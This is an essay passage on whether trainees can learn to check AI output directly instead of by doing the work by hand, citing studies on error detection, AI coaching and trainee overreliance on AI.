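Perhaps firms don't need trainees to learn by doing the work by hand, because they can teach checking directly. Building inspectors, for example, don't have to spend years laying bricks first. In the running example, a trainee could check four AI drafts in the hour it takes to write one by hand. If each draft contained a planted error and a trainer pointed out any the trainee missed, an hour of checking could teach more about errors than an hour of writing.

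Ma and colleagues provide some support for this. They also had participants review a flawed analysis without AI. About 70% noticed that it had wrongly left out a group of people, which was clear from the text. But nobody, including the expert data scientists, noticed that the text described a negative relationship when the figures showed practically none. Years of doing such work hadn't taught the experts to compare every claim with its number, a habit that a trainer could teach a beginner.

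AI can also help teach skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathetic communication while an AI assessed and guided them. On most measures they improved by 0.98 standard deviations, enough to move an average person ahead of about 84% of people who hadn't improved. In this trial the people did the work and the AI checked it, the reverse of delegation. Nobody has shown that AI can coach people to check AI output.

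Good habits can't replace knowledge of the subject. To find the circular model, participants had to understand why a model shouldn't predict a label from the same information that defines it. One designer admitted that she "cannot really pick out issues" but kept reading the agent's output, and she ended up with a weak analysis.

Involving people more closely in the AI's work doesn't give them that knowledge either. In *Mitigating knowledge imbalance in AI-advised decision-making through collaborative user involvement* (Gomez, Unberath and Huang, 2023), people without specialist knowledge identified uncommon birds with an AI's help, and those who helped produce its suggestions became more willing to agree with them. A trainee who works alongside an AI could also come to trust it more without getting better at finding its mistakes.

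Trainees therefore probably need both subject knowledge and practice at checking. Anthropic found that most of the gain comes between the novice and intermediate levels. If its expertise ratings are reliable, this suggests that the knowledge needn't take decades to acquire. But no study has compared people who learned checking directly with people who learned it by doing the work.

Doing some tasks by hand takes fairly little extra time and may help people keep the skill they need to check the rest. If an analyst delegates 40 one-hour tasks a week and each still takes 35 minutes with checking, delegation saves 1,000 minutes. Doing four of the tasks by hand gives up only 100 of those minutes. Nobody knows whether one task in ten is enough to build or maintain the skill, and a beginner would surely need more than an experienced analyst.

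The firm would also have to make sure that people did those tasks by hand. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. Participants complied only after the researchers switched to another recruitment platform and recorded participants' screens.
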